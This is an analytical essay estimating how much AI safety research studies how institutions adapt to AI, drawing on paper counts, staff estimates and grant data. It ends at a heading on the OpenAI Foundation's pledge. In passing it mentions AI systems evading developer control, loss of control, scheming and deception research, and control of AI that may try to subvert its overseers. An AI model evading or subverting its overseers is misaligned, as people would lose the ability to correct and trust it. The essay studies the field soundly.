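# Do AI safety researchers neglect how institutions adapt to AI?

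## What counts as research on models and what counts as research on institutions

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers usually study general-purpose AI models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of data to write, code, plan and operate other software. Four kinds of organization do most of this research. The companies that build the leading models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams. University groups study the same models from outside the companies. Nonprofits such as METR test models for dangerous abilities, and some governments run institutes that do the same, such as the UK AI Security Institute. All four contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence. Researchers from universities and nonprofits wrote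 most of it, the UK institute supplied the secretariat, and AI companies commented on drafts.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes a terrorist getting a model's help with a pathogen. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as damage to labor markets and human autonomy, come from wide adoption.

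Much of the field's concern is with catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control over society's direction. There is no agreed threshold for catastrophe. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets one legal threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) that gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

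Under SB 53's wording, a catastrophe is a single incident with a model at its center. Suppose that over twenty years ministries, banks and armies hand one decision after another to AI systems, until no human institution could take the decisions back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. It would count as a catastrophe in the broad sense, but SB 53 would not cover it because there is no single incident.

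### The model, the developer and the institution

We classify research by whether researchers study or try to change the model, the company that develops it, or an institution that has to adapt to it.

Model-property research studies the model itself. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Red-teamers attack it to find out how it fails. Others train it to refuse dangerous requests, or test whether it could help a novice make a weapon. Developer-governance research studies the company's published safety framework, the auditors it lets in, the license it might one day need, and the protection it owes to employees who report a danger.

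Research on institutional adaptation concerns how courts, employers, agencies, schools, hospitals and other institutions respond to AI. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a 2026 essay in Noema, Weyl, Evans and White note that American unemployment insurance developed around mass layoffs at single employers, so it is a poor fit for AI that takes over tasks piecemeal across many jobs. They add that courts may face a flood of legal filings that seem plausible but don't hold up. A researcher can study what either institution should do about this without examining a model's internals or writing rules for an AI developer such as Anthropic.

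Catalogues of AI research can easily group work on developers and work on institutions together as "governance". In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify some 69,000 conference papers, and their list of safety topics has a single entry for policy and governance. A paper on licensing AI developers and a paper on retraining paralegals could both fall under it. But the paper on paralegals might not count as safety research at all, because the classification defines AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, which makes the model the object of study almost by definition. Regulation, public-sector AI and labor have separate entries under AI ethics. Silva and Oduro chose this narrow definition to match the safety frameworks of the leading developers, and they acknowledge that it is a choice.

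Some of the field's own agendas use a wider definition of AI safety that includes the study of institutions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on incident response and societal resilience, and Bengio and colleagues end their discussion of risk management with a chapter on resilience. Anyone who counts papers has to decide whether to accept this wider definition.

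Most governance research probably concerns AI developers. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) write that most efforts in AI governance focus on frontier companies, and they point to four projects that grade or compare those companies' safety practices. One reason they give is that training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and the supply chain for that power is highly concentrated, so governments have a few obvious places to apply pressure. The companies and agencies that use AI are scattered and have no comparable choke point.

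Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reach a similar view in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They say that much of frontier governance works at the level of the model, through tests for dangerous capabilities, security for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training that makes the model behave. They also describe governance of the systems that people build on top of models, of the organizations that provide them, of AI agents and of cloud computing, with societal resilience as a complement to these layers. Two groups who know the field well therefore agree that most of its attention goes to models. Neither group has counted, and the four grading projects are only an illustration, so this is an informed impression for now.

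Simons and colleagues are interested in companies that fit the scheme badly. These deployers take a model, often one they didn't train, build it into an agent (a system that plans and acts on a user's behalf) and sell the agent to others. Their test case is Microsoft. A deployer can count as a developer or as an institution that has to adapt to AI, depending on the study. Research on the safeguards that Microsoft builds into its agents is close to developer governance, since it concerns a supplier's duties. Research on how a hospital that buys the agents makes sure a nurse can still overrule them is about adaptation. Each study therefore needs its own label, and the same company can appear under more than one.

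### Adaptation, with capability and use held fixed

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., May 2024) gives the most exact account of the institutional side. It defines adaptation as lowering the harm that society can expect "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability", where diffusion means how widely people have and use the capability.

The two uses of "given" in the definition mean that adaptation holds both AI's capability and its spread fixed. Let H(c, d, s) be the expected harm when AI has capability c, has spread through society to degree d, and society is in state s. We can reduce H by lowering c, by not building the more capable system, or by lowering d, by keeping it from most people. Adaptation leaves c and d unchanged and moves society from s to some s′ for which H(c, d, s′) is smaller than H(c, d, s).

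Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, which is one reason to hold c and d fixed. Another is that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. If a capability is going to spread anyway, the only thing left to influence is how much damage it does.

Their framework traces harm from AI through three steps: someone uses an AI system in a harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. An intervention can target any of these steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence keeps the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider effects.

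In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to attack a power grid, and none of the responses involves changing the AI system the group used. Avoidance includes international agreements that make it easier to trace and prosecute the group, and better detection of intruders in the grid's systems. Defence includes AI tools that find and patch weaknesses before an attacker can exploit them, and networks through which operators warn each other. If the attack succeeds anyway, remedy includes backup power for hospitals, engineers who have practiced restarting the grid, and compensation for the victims.

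A list of measures is of limited use when the technology keeps changing, so Bernardi and colleagues add a three-step cycle. Society first identifies and assesses the risks an AI system brings. It then looks for possible responses and assesses them. Finally, it puts the chosen responses into practice, measures whether they work, and starts again. The researchers call the capacity to keep this cycle going "resilience". They expect the last step to fail often because the people who must act have not understood the problem, the institutions lack money or skill, or the response needs several countries to agree.

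Read strictly, the definition of adaptation includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because that research can also reduce harm at a fixed capability and a fixed level of use. Bernardi and colleagues seem to accept this. Their defences against a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers include heavy investment in making AI systems act in accordance with human wishes, which is a central example of research on models. The definition therefore can't separate research on models from research on institutions, and the two have to be distinguished by the object being changed. Institutional adaptation covers changes in law, labor markets, public agencies, firms and professions that lower the harm, and excludes changes to the model.

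"Resilience" is ambiguous too. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability of societal systems to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks, but the measures they list under it include third-party audits before a model's release, which examine the developer and its product. Gandhi and colleagues, in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), point to a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adapting, which may mean giving it up. A labor office that processes twice as many claims is coping, while one that stops organizing its help around layoffs is adapting. Simons and colleagues raise a political worry that talk of resilience can make a technology look inevitable and shift responsibility for its effects to the people who experience them. That is a fair worry about how companies might use the word, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that some measures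 reduce harm at a given level of use.

Weyl and colleagues describe alignment as "a two-sided problem" and call this neglected side reverse alignment. They mean creating and redesigning institutions, norms, skills and governance so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits widely. The goal of sharing benefits makes reverse alignment broader than adaptation. For example, their program includes a market that would pay people for the data on which companies train models. Such a market might be fair and useful, but its purpose is to divide a gain, and it would at best reduce expected harm as a side effect. They also want to help AI spread well, rather than holding capability and diffusion fixed. The term is useful for describing how society adjusts to AI systems as well as the reverse, but it is too loose as a category for counting research.

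Research on adaptation is easy to confuse with AI ethics, which Silva and Oduro define as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. AI ethics is defined by the kind of harm it addresses and adaptation by what changes, so some research is both. For example, work on an appeals procedure for people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a benefit is both, because it addresses such a harm by changing an institution. Removing a racial bias from a model is AI ethics but not adaptation, because it changes the model.

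The other related category is capability restraint, which means slowing or steering the development of AI so that safety work has time to keep up. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes individual from collective restraint. A single company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to work on safety, or drop out of the race. Collective restraint needs several parties to slow down together, through domestic regulation or an international agreement. In the notation above, restraint acts on c and d, and adaptation acts on s.

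The two are still closely connected in practice. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages, which holds d down for a while and gives institutions time to change. But institutions may not use that time. Carlsmith mentions that one way restraint could backfire is if a backlog of AI progress builds up during a pause and then reaches a civilization that has not adapted to it.

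### Hard cases

Some research has more than one object, such as work on a test for dangerous capabilities that triggers a legal duty. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the idea behind such a test. A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability, such as expertise that would help spread weapons of mass destruction, and a model that reaches it must have further safeguards. SB 53 gives the idea some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework that sets out their thresholds and safeguards, and to comply with it or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Asking what each researcher studies still separates the work clearly in this case, since the scientist who designs the test is studying a model and the lawyer who asks whether companies should set their own thresholds is studying developers. The arrangement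 is written into a statute but leaves courts, employers and hospitals no better prepared, so a catalogue that sorted research by legal vocabulary would misclassify it.

A liability rule that makes AI companies pay for the harm their models cause is harder to classify. Bernardi and colleagues observe that penalties are imposed after harm occurs but serve mainly to deter it. If the rule is meant to deter, it acts on the company's precautions, and research on it is developer governance. But a liability rule also compensates victims, and it needs courts that can decide who caused what when the role of AI is indirect. Bengio and colleagues classify liability as a resilience measure that helps society adapt to synthetic media. It is sensible to classify a study by what it explains. If it explains how much testing a company does before release, it is about the developer. If it explains how judges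 handle proof, or how insurers price the risk for a hospital, it is about institutions. Many papers do both, and someone who must choose a single label will go by the main finding and sometimes misclassify the paper.

The reporting duty in SB 53 is less of an adaptation than it looks, because the statute doesn't let the office that receives the reports order a company to fix or stop anything. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review the reports and, from January 2027, publish an anonymized summary each year. It may also pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, for breaches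 such as a failure to report.

This supplies information for the first step of the three-step cycle but does not ensure that the other two happen. The law changes what a developer must do and barely changes what California can do, so it belongs to developer governance. It would move toward adaptation if the office, or another agency that later receives the information, gained the staff and authority to respond. That may already be happening. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, described a gap in the law's coverage, and LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported the governor's response that September. In the November press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California promised next steps on mandatory standards and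 oversight. Mandatory standards would again be rules for developers, but plans for the state's own agencies could be adaptation if they prepare those agencies to act.

A company's index of AI use is hard to classify for a different reason, because its subject is not clearly any of the three. Anthropic (2026) tracks how people across the economy use its model Claude, with the stated aim of giving researchers and policymakers time to prepare. One edition drew on a week of usage in February 2026. The index mostly measures diffusion, which the definition of adaptation holds fixed. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also includes first findings from a survey of users about how AI is changing their work, which the company could not see from their conversations.

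The survey is research on work, and work is an institution in the relevant sense. The usage data are harder to classify, but if they belong to either category, it is research on institutions, since they describe what people do with the model rather than the model's own properties. Measurement can teach us about institutions, but it helps them adapt only if bodies such as employment offices can use the results. Weyl and colleagues point out that developers have detailed signals about how work is changing, while the state and its partners lack the data-sharing arrangements and the analysts to turn those signals into training or usable credentials.

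The last example is credentials that prove a person is human. As AI makes documents, voices and faces easy to fake, Weyl and colleagues call for cryptographic tools that let people show they are unique, real human beings without revealing who they are. Bernardi and colleagues list a similar check for social media accounts among their measures against election manipulation. This research counts as institutional adaptation because it changes how banks, platforms and government offices decide whom they are dealing with, and leaves AI models unchanged. Weyl and colleagues stress that those sectors would have to reform together for the credentials to work. Because the research is highly technical, a reader who equates "technical" with "about models" would wrongly group it with interpretability. Cryptographers do much of this work, and they may never describe it as AI safety and may publish it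 where nobody who counts safety papers will look.

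## What share of safety papers studies institutions

Several groups have sorted AI papers by topic, so we can check whether safety research mostly studies models. At the large machine learning conferences, a little over 1% of safety papers are about policy, governance or strategy. Adding the ethics literature and counting generously raises the figure to about 4%. All of these counts combine research on institutional adaptation with research on developer governance, so neither figure measures institutional adaptation alone.

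### Policy papers at the conferences

The best-documented count comes from Silva and Oduro, who collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by four machine learning conferences, three language processing conferences and three AI ethics conferences. The ethics conferences are small and supply only 2.5% of the papers.

Language models sorted the papers in two stages. In the first, a cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or everything else. Its instructions were to keep borderline papers, because the second stage could remove a wrongly kept paper but could not recover a dropped one. In the second stage, a model with longer instructions reread the kept papers, discarded those that treated safety or ethics as a side note, and gave each of the others one main topic from a fixed list. This left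 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

Policy and governance accounts for 21 of the safety papers, and strategy and forecasting for six. Together they make up 1.2% of the total. Interpretability has 761 papers, about 28 times as many as those two topics combined. Red-teaming has 422 and alignment training has 398, which brings the share of the three largest topics to 72%.

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by rerunning both stages on samples of the papers with a model from another developer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when two raters always agree. Kappa was 0.89 on whether to keep a paper at all, 0.83 on its broad group of topics, and only 0.46 on whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to stay in. The last score is low partly because 77% of papers passed this test, so two models would often agree by chance,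 and kappa discounts such agreement heavily. Gwet's AC1, a statistic better suited to lopsided categories, was 0.79. One of the researchers also reviewed the 34 papers on which the models disagreed about centrality and agreed with the original model on 29.

These scores are good enough for a category with several hundred papers, but less reassuring for the policy category, which has only 27. The two models put 15% of papers in different topic groups, and nobody checked the topics by hand. If just 1% of the other 2,155 safety papers were misfiled policy papers, correcting this would add about 22 papers and raise the share from 1.2% to 2.2%. If the model had wrongly labeled other papers as policy, correcting that could remove most of the 27. The count is therefore much better evidence that very few safety papers are about policy than it is for any exact share.

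A public tracker of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the same machine learning conferences, shows a similar result. It covers 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, and classifies 2,328 of them as safety papers. Of these, 657 are on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 26 on policy and governance, and eight on strategy and forecasting. The last two categories make up 1.5% of the safety papers.

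This match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two counts share many papers, both used models from DeepSeek, and their lists of topics are nearly the same. The result is repeatable under one definition of safety, but another definition might give a different result.

The share of papers counted as safety research can depend heavily on how safety is defined. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, reports more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025 at the main machine learning and language conferences, about 12% of all papers there. For the same year, Silva and Oduro found 1,282, or 6.4%. The two sets of conferences differ somewhat, but *Brainrot*'s broader definition of safety probably explains most of the gap, since its largest safety topic is information hazards (roughly, leaks of private or dangerous information).

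Even under this wider definition, few papers study how people and professions change. Only ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to "cognitive and mental health", the category that includes deskilling and addiction. Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because they leave the work to AI, and hospitals and law firms will have to deal with it if it happens. If all ten papers were among the 2,000 on safety, they would make up 0.5% of that group.

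### What the papers use as evidence

A paper's topic doesn't always show what evidence it uses. A paper on interpretability, for example, could in principle involve doctors who use the explanations at work.

Safety papers rarely include studies of people, evidence from deployed systems or audits. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence in each paper, allowing more than one kind per paper. Automated metrics, such as a model's score on a benchmark, appear in 93.8% of safety papers, while 37.6% analyze the inside of a model and 21.4% design attacks on one. Studies of people appear in 1.1% (about 24 papers over six years), evidence from deployed systems in 0.8% (about 17) and audits in 0.4% (about nine). Ethics papers also rely mostly on automated metrics (68.5%), but 10.5% include studies of people, 4.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 4.9% include audits.

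These figures are relevant because benchmarks can't answer some questions about institutions. To find out whether nurses overrule a bad AI recommendation, someone has to watch nurses or look at hospital records. But the 0.8% isn't the share of papers that study institutions, because a legal scholar can write a useful paper about liability without data from a deployed system, and a researcher who has such data may study only how the model behaves.

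Only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers (11.3%) have even one sentence in their abstract about a harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. The share barely changed while the number of safety papers grew more than thirtyfold. But the coding rule excluded general references to "harmful content" and to catastrophic risk, so an abstract that warned of catastrophe and mentioned no other harm to people would count as mentioning none. The figure shows that safety researchers seldom describe everyday victims, but it is a poor test of whether they care about serious harm.

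The figure most likely to cause confusion comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help classify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses and behaviors, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These topics appeared in 4% of the company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the university papers (217 of 3,578), with credit for each paper split among its authors' institutions.

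The 4% and 6% don't show that institutions get more attention than the 1.2% suggests, because they are shares of all research on generative AI, most of which has nothing to do with safety. The search is also crude. It counts any paper with "clinician" in its abstract as medical and any paper with "financial" as finance, so a paper on a model that summarizes company accounts would count. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were also safety and reliability papers. The search also had no terms for courts, schools, unemployment or public agencies, so it would probably have missed a study of how judges cope with filings written by AI.

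Strauss and colleagues measured how often researchers at leading institutions mention certain risky uses of AI, and found that they rarely do. For example, they found no company papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four papers in the whole database on the moderation and filtering that companies rely on in practice. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk.

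They also sorted the 1,178 safety and reliability papers into eight topics, and found that policy and governance was consistently a low priority at the companies. Their definition of this topic covers legal frameworks, corporate transparency, technical disclosures and standards for developing and deploying AI, most of which is about governing AI developers.

### How the boundary sets the answer

The count of 27 papers leaves out research on institutions that is labeled as ethics. Among the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's data, 183 are on governance and law: 140 on regulation and standards, 25 on AI in the public sector, and 18 on anti-discrimination and rights law. Another 58 are on "labor and data work".

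If we count all of these as research on institutions, the total is 27 + 183 + 58 = 268 papers. Since that total includes ethics papers, the denominator should include them too, which makes it 2,182 + 4,226 = 6,408. The share is then 268 / 6,408, or 4.2%, about three and a half times the first figure. The difference comes only from which papers we count, and the table adds two more ways to count them using the same data.

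| Papers counted as research on institutions | Compared with | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers on policy and strategy | All safety papers | 27 of 2,182 | 1.2% |
| The same, plus ethics papers on governance, law and labor | All safety and ethics papers | 268 of 6,408 | 4.2% |
| The same 268 papers | Safety papers plus the 241 added ethics papers | 268 of 2,423 | 11.1% |
| Only the ethics papers on the public sector and on labor | All safety and ethics papers | 83 of 6,408 | 1.3% |

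The share is 11.1% if regulation and labor count as AI safety but fairness and privacy do not. I think this is hard to defend as a description of the data, because it requires the 241 added papers to be about serious harm from advanced AI, and papers on anti-discrimination law usually are not. The last row instead drops the papers on regulation, on the view that they mostly concern what AI developers must do, and the resulting share is almost the same as the one we started with.

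Even the last row probably overstates the share, because "labor" here seems to mean the people who label and clean data for AI companies. The category's name suggests this, and Silva and Oduro put it next to participatory design in a group called "participation and power". These workers' conditions matter, but research on them is mostly about the supply chain of AI and does little to prepare an employment office for layoffs.

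A second mapping of the literature supports this reading. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. One of them read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three categories from a list of risks and a list of remedies. The first version of their paper gives the full counts. Among the remedies in the ethics half, labor and crowdwork conditions come up 59 times, and displacement and the distribution of productivity gains come up nine times. (Crowdworkers do small online tasks for pay, such as rating a model's answers.) Among the risks, job displacement, wage polarization and mass unemployment together come up 15 times, algorithmic management of workers 22 times and deskilling nine times.

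Fifteen of the 1,775 papers in the ethics half study mass job loss. That is less than 1%, which makes the topic about as rare there as policy research is among the safety papers. By contrast, gaps in liability and accountability come up 161 times, so adding the ethics literature brings in a lot of material about law and very little about labor markets.

The list of 70 remedies in the safety half has no category for labor, courts or legislation, although the papers include work from policy organizations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND. The nearest entries include post-deployment monitoring (50 papers) and risk assessments and audits (150). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up their lists after exploring the data, so the absence is some evidence that few papers needed such a category. The evidence is weak because, once the list was fixed, a paper on labor law had to go under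 another heading.

### Two literatures with few shared authors

Whether safety researchers should get credit for the ethics papers depends on whether the two groups work together, and mostly they don't. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched twelve conferences for keywords from both fields, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

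Safety and ethics researchers are also less connected through coauthorship than chance would predict. Moving from coauthor to coauthor, one can get from a safety researcher to 16.9% of ethics researchers within five steps, against 21.5% if the labels "safety" and "ethics" were distributed at random over the same network. Roytburg and Miller put more emphasis on another result, that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. This impresses me less, because the figure is still 52.9% with random labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have very many coauthors.

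A coauthorship network doesn't show whether researchers read each other's work without writing together. The study also defines "safety" very broadly. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of its safety papers in their own collection, but only 27% of those met their narrower definition of safety. Most of the others were about the reliability of ordinary models or were general machine learning. The divide is therefore between ethics researchers and a large group of technical researchers, many of whom would not call themselves AI safety researchers.

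Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring whether researchers in each field take up the other's work. They had a language model score the full text of each paper on how far it engages with the other field and how far it combines the concerns of both. The model placed 95.4% of papers in a category they call disengagement. That figure overstates the neglect, because it includes papers with no particular reason to engage, such as a paper on how image classifiers handle noisy data, which need not discuss algorithmic injustice. Still, the model placed only 59 of more than 3,500 papers in the category for serious attempts to bridge the fields.

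Roughly 1.2% of safety researchers' conference papers are about policy. The 4.2% figure also covers ethics researchers, a largely separate group, whose work accounts for nearly all of the difference.

### What conference papers leave out

Machine learning conferences don't publish law or economics. An economist who studies how AI changes hiring will submit the paper to an economics journal, and a law professor will submit an article on evidence to a law review. Policy organizations mostly publish reports on their own websites. Silva and Oduro left out journals, workshops, preprints and industry reports, and the tracker has similar gaps. For example, neither count would include the Carnegie Endowment's report on if-then commitments.

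Some technical topics that nobody thinks the field ignores also have few papers in the same data. There are 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, one on biological risk and two on control, which is the attempt to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers. Together these 28 papers make up 1.3% of the total, almost exactly the share of policy and strategy. Yet Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research among those working on control, so two conference papers are weak evidence that the field neglects it. Much of this work must appear elsewhere, and some of the work on institutions may too.

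The best survey of what appears elsewhere, by Arb Research, can't be used to estimate what share of the work studies institutions. It draws on preprints and forum posts as well as papers, and organizes some 800 links. But it covers only technical work and deliberately excludes policy, strategy, resilience, standards and legislation. That scope is reasonable for a review of technical safety, but it means that anyone who calculated shares from the review would find almost nothing on institutions.

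Titles and abstracts also leave out some work on institutions. A paper on a test for dangerous capabilities might end with a plan for how hospitals should prepare. A model that reads the abstract and must name one main topic will classify the paper as testing.

Companies' publications are also an unreliable guide to what their staff work on. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model sort 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title into safety, capabilities and other, with no category for institutions. Commenters pointed out that the count missed a separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts, and that companies publish little of the research that improves their best models. Research on institutions can go uncounted too, since a briefing for a minister may never become a paper.

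Most of these gaps make research on institutions look rarer than it is. It accounts for 27 of the 2,182 papers. Its share would reach 10% if the count had missed about 210 reports and articles from the same six years that qualify as AI safety and concern policy or institutions, which doesn't seem far-fetched. To reach half, the count would have to have missed about 2,100. Both figures are too low, because they assume that the missing literature contains no technical work, and the 800 links in a single year's review show that it contains a lot.

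I would therefore estimate that 1% to 4% of safety papers at AI conferences study institutions, counting policy, governance, law and labor together. The lower figure uses the narrow definition of safety that leading developers use, and the upper figure includes the ethics literature. There is no good figure for safety research as a whole, including journals and reports. That share could be several times higher than 1%, but most safety research would still be about models unless a very large body of work has gone uncounted.

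The share for adaptation alone is unknown. Judging by the category names, much of the work in these counts seems to be on developer governance, so adaptation presumably makes up less than 4% at the conferences, unless many papers on it are filed under headings such as security or misinformation. Two people could find out in a few days by reading the 268 abstracts and labeling each one by what the research is meant to change.

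## Where the people and the money go, and whether money steers research

Papers about policy or institutions make up a few percent of the safety literature at AI conferences, but the field divides its people and grants much more evenly. In September 2025 one analyst estimated the number of full-time AI safety staff at each organization in the field. The totals were about 620 people at technical organizations and 490 at non-technical ones, so 44% worked at non-technical organizations. The same analyst's estimate for 2022 was 300 at technical organizations and 100 at non-technical ones, or 25%.

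These figures are consistent with the paper counts, because most non-technical staff write reports, brief officials, work for regulators or campaign. The share of people who study how institutions adapt is therefore far below 44%.

### What the non-technical staff do

The analyst's entries add up to 223 people at organizations labeled as governance, 161 at research organizations, 79 at advocacy groups and 20 in forecasting. The remaining six support whistleblowers or monitor AI companies. The list has no label for labor, courts or adaptation.

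The largest entry is the European AI Office, which has 50 people and oversees the European Union's rules for developers of general-purpose models. The Centre for the Governance of AI has 40. Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of more powerful systems, has 20. Much of this work aims to govern AI developers or restrain AI, and it would do little to prepare an employment office or a court for AI.

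Five organizations on the list have remits that clearly extend to how the rest of society uses AI: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25 people), the Ada Lovelace Institute (15), the AI Now Institute (15), Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (5) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (5). If all 65 people worked on adaptation, they would make up 13% of the non-technical staff and 6% of the whole field. Not all of them do, since these organizations also study the ethics of AI and the conduct of its developers, but some people at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere surely work on it. A reasonable but rough guess is that a few dozen people across the whole list work on adaptation.

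The headcount is rough. The analyst found organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 people, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. Anthropic is listed with 40 technical staff and no governance staff, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each listed with 10 governance staff.

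The list's most serious gap is probably in universities, where many people work on safety without belonging to a self-described safety organization. If the list missed 500 technical academics, the non-technical share would fall from 44% to 30%. But it may also have missed social scientists who study AI policy, and counting them would raise the share again. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that almost everyone in AI safety is a technical researcher, but not to determine whether the number of people working on adaptation is closer to 20 or 100.

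### What grants have paid for

Grants followed a similar pattern up to 2023. In a public dataset of 79 safety grants worth $764 million in total, yearly grants for governance grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance received 43% of the two categories' combined funding that year, close to its share of the staff.

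The 46-fold rise since 2018 depends partly on how one large grant is counted. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Spread evenly, that is $11 million a year, more than the series total for all of governance in 2022. The grant evidently isn't counted this way in the series, and including it would make the growth look much flatter.

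The two categories also don't cover everything that funders paid for in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, gave $42.3 million that year, about as much as both categories together. The largest category in the whole dataset is field-building, with $326 million for work such as fellowships, regranting programs and new institutes. A fellow may become an interpretability researcher or a labor economist, so nobody can assign this money to either side without knowing what the fellows went on to do.

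The dataset also combines program budgets with other kinds of funding. Governments account for about $339 million of the $764 million, and several of their entries are program budgets, so some of that money may not have been paid out yet. Canada's entry, for example, is a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and the British government's includes £100 million for what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the government money is for field-building, evaluations and robustness.

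As with the paper counts, "governance" here includes both developer governance and adaptation. The dataset lists recipients only in free-text notes, so separating the two would require checking each grant.

Funding has grown so much since 2023 that the older proportions may no longer hold. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. The table gives rough estimates for the larger private funders and lists the priorities that they or their main donors have stated.

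| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated priorities in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Broad, including technical research and US policy |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Frontier AI, digital minds |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
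| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Restricting AI, positive uses of AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | Open grant rounds |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Left to individual grantmakers |

The 2026 column contains forecasts. Longview's figure, for example, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. Some money appears twice because funders give through one another.

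Coefficient Giving's share matters most, but how it divides its money between work on models and work on institutions is unknown. The clearest evidence about its priorities is a $40 million call for proposals on technical safety, announced in 2025, which equals a tenth of its estimated giving for that year. The rest presumably includes much more technical research, as well as policy work and training programs, so the call doesn't show how the foundation divides its budget.

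Tallinn's published priorities are more specific and include certification of data centers, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, labeling requirements and off-switches. Liability laws could help courts deal with harm from AI. Most of the others target developers or the technology, and the list has nothing on employment or the capacity of public agencies.

### The OpenAI Foundation's pledge and its payments

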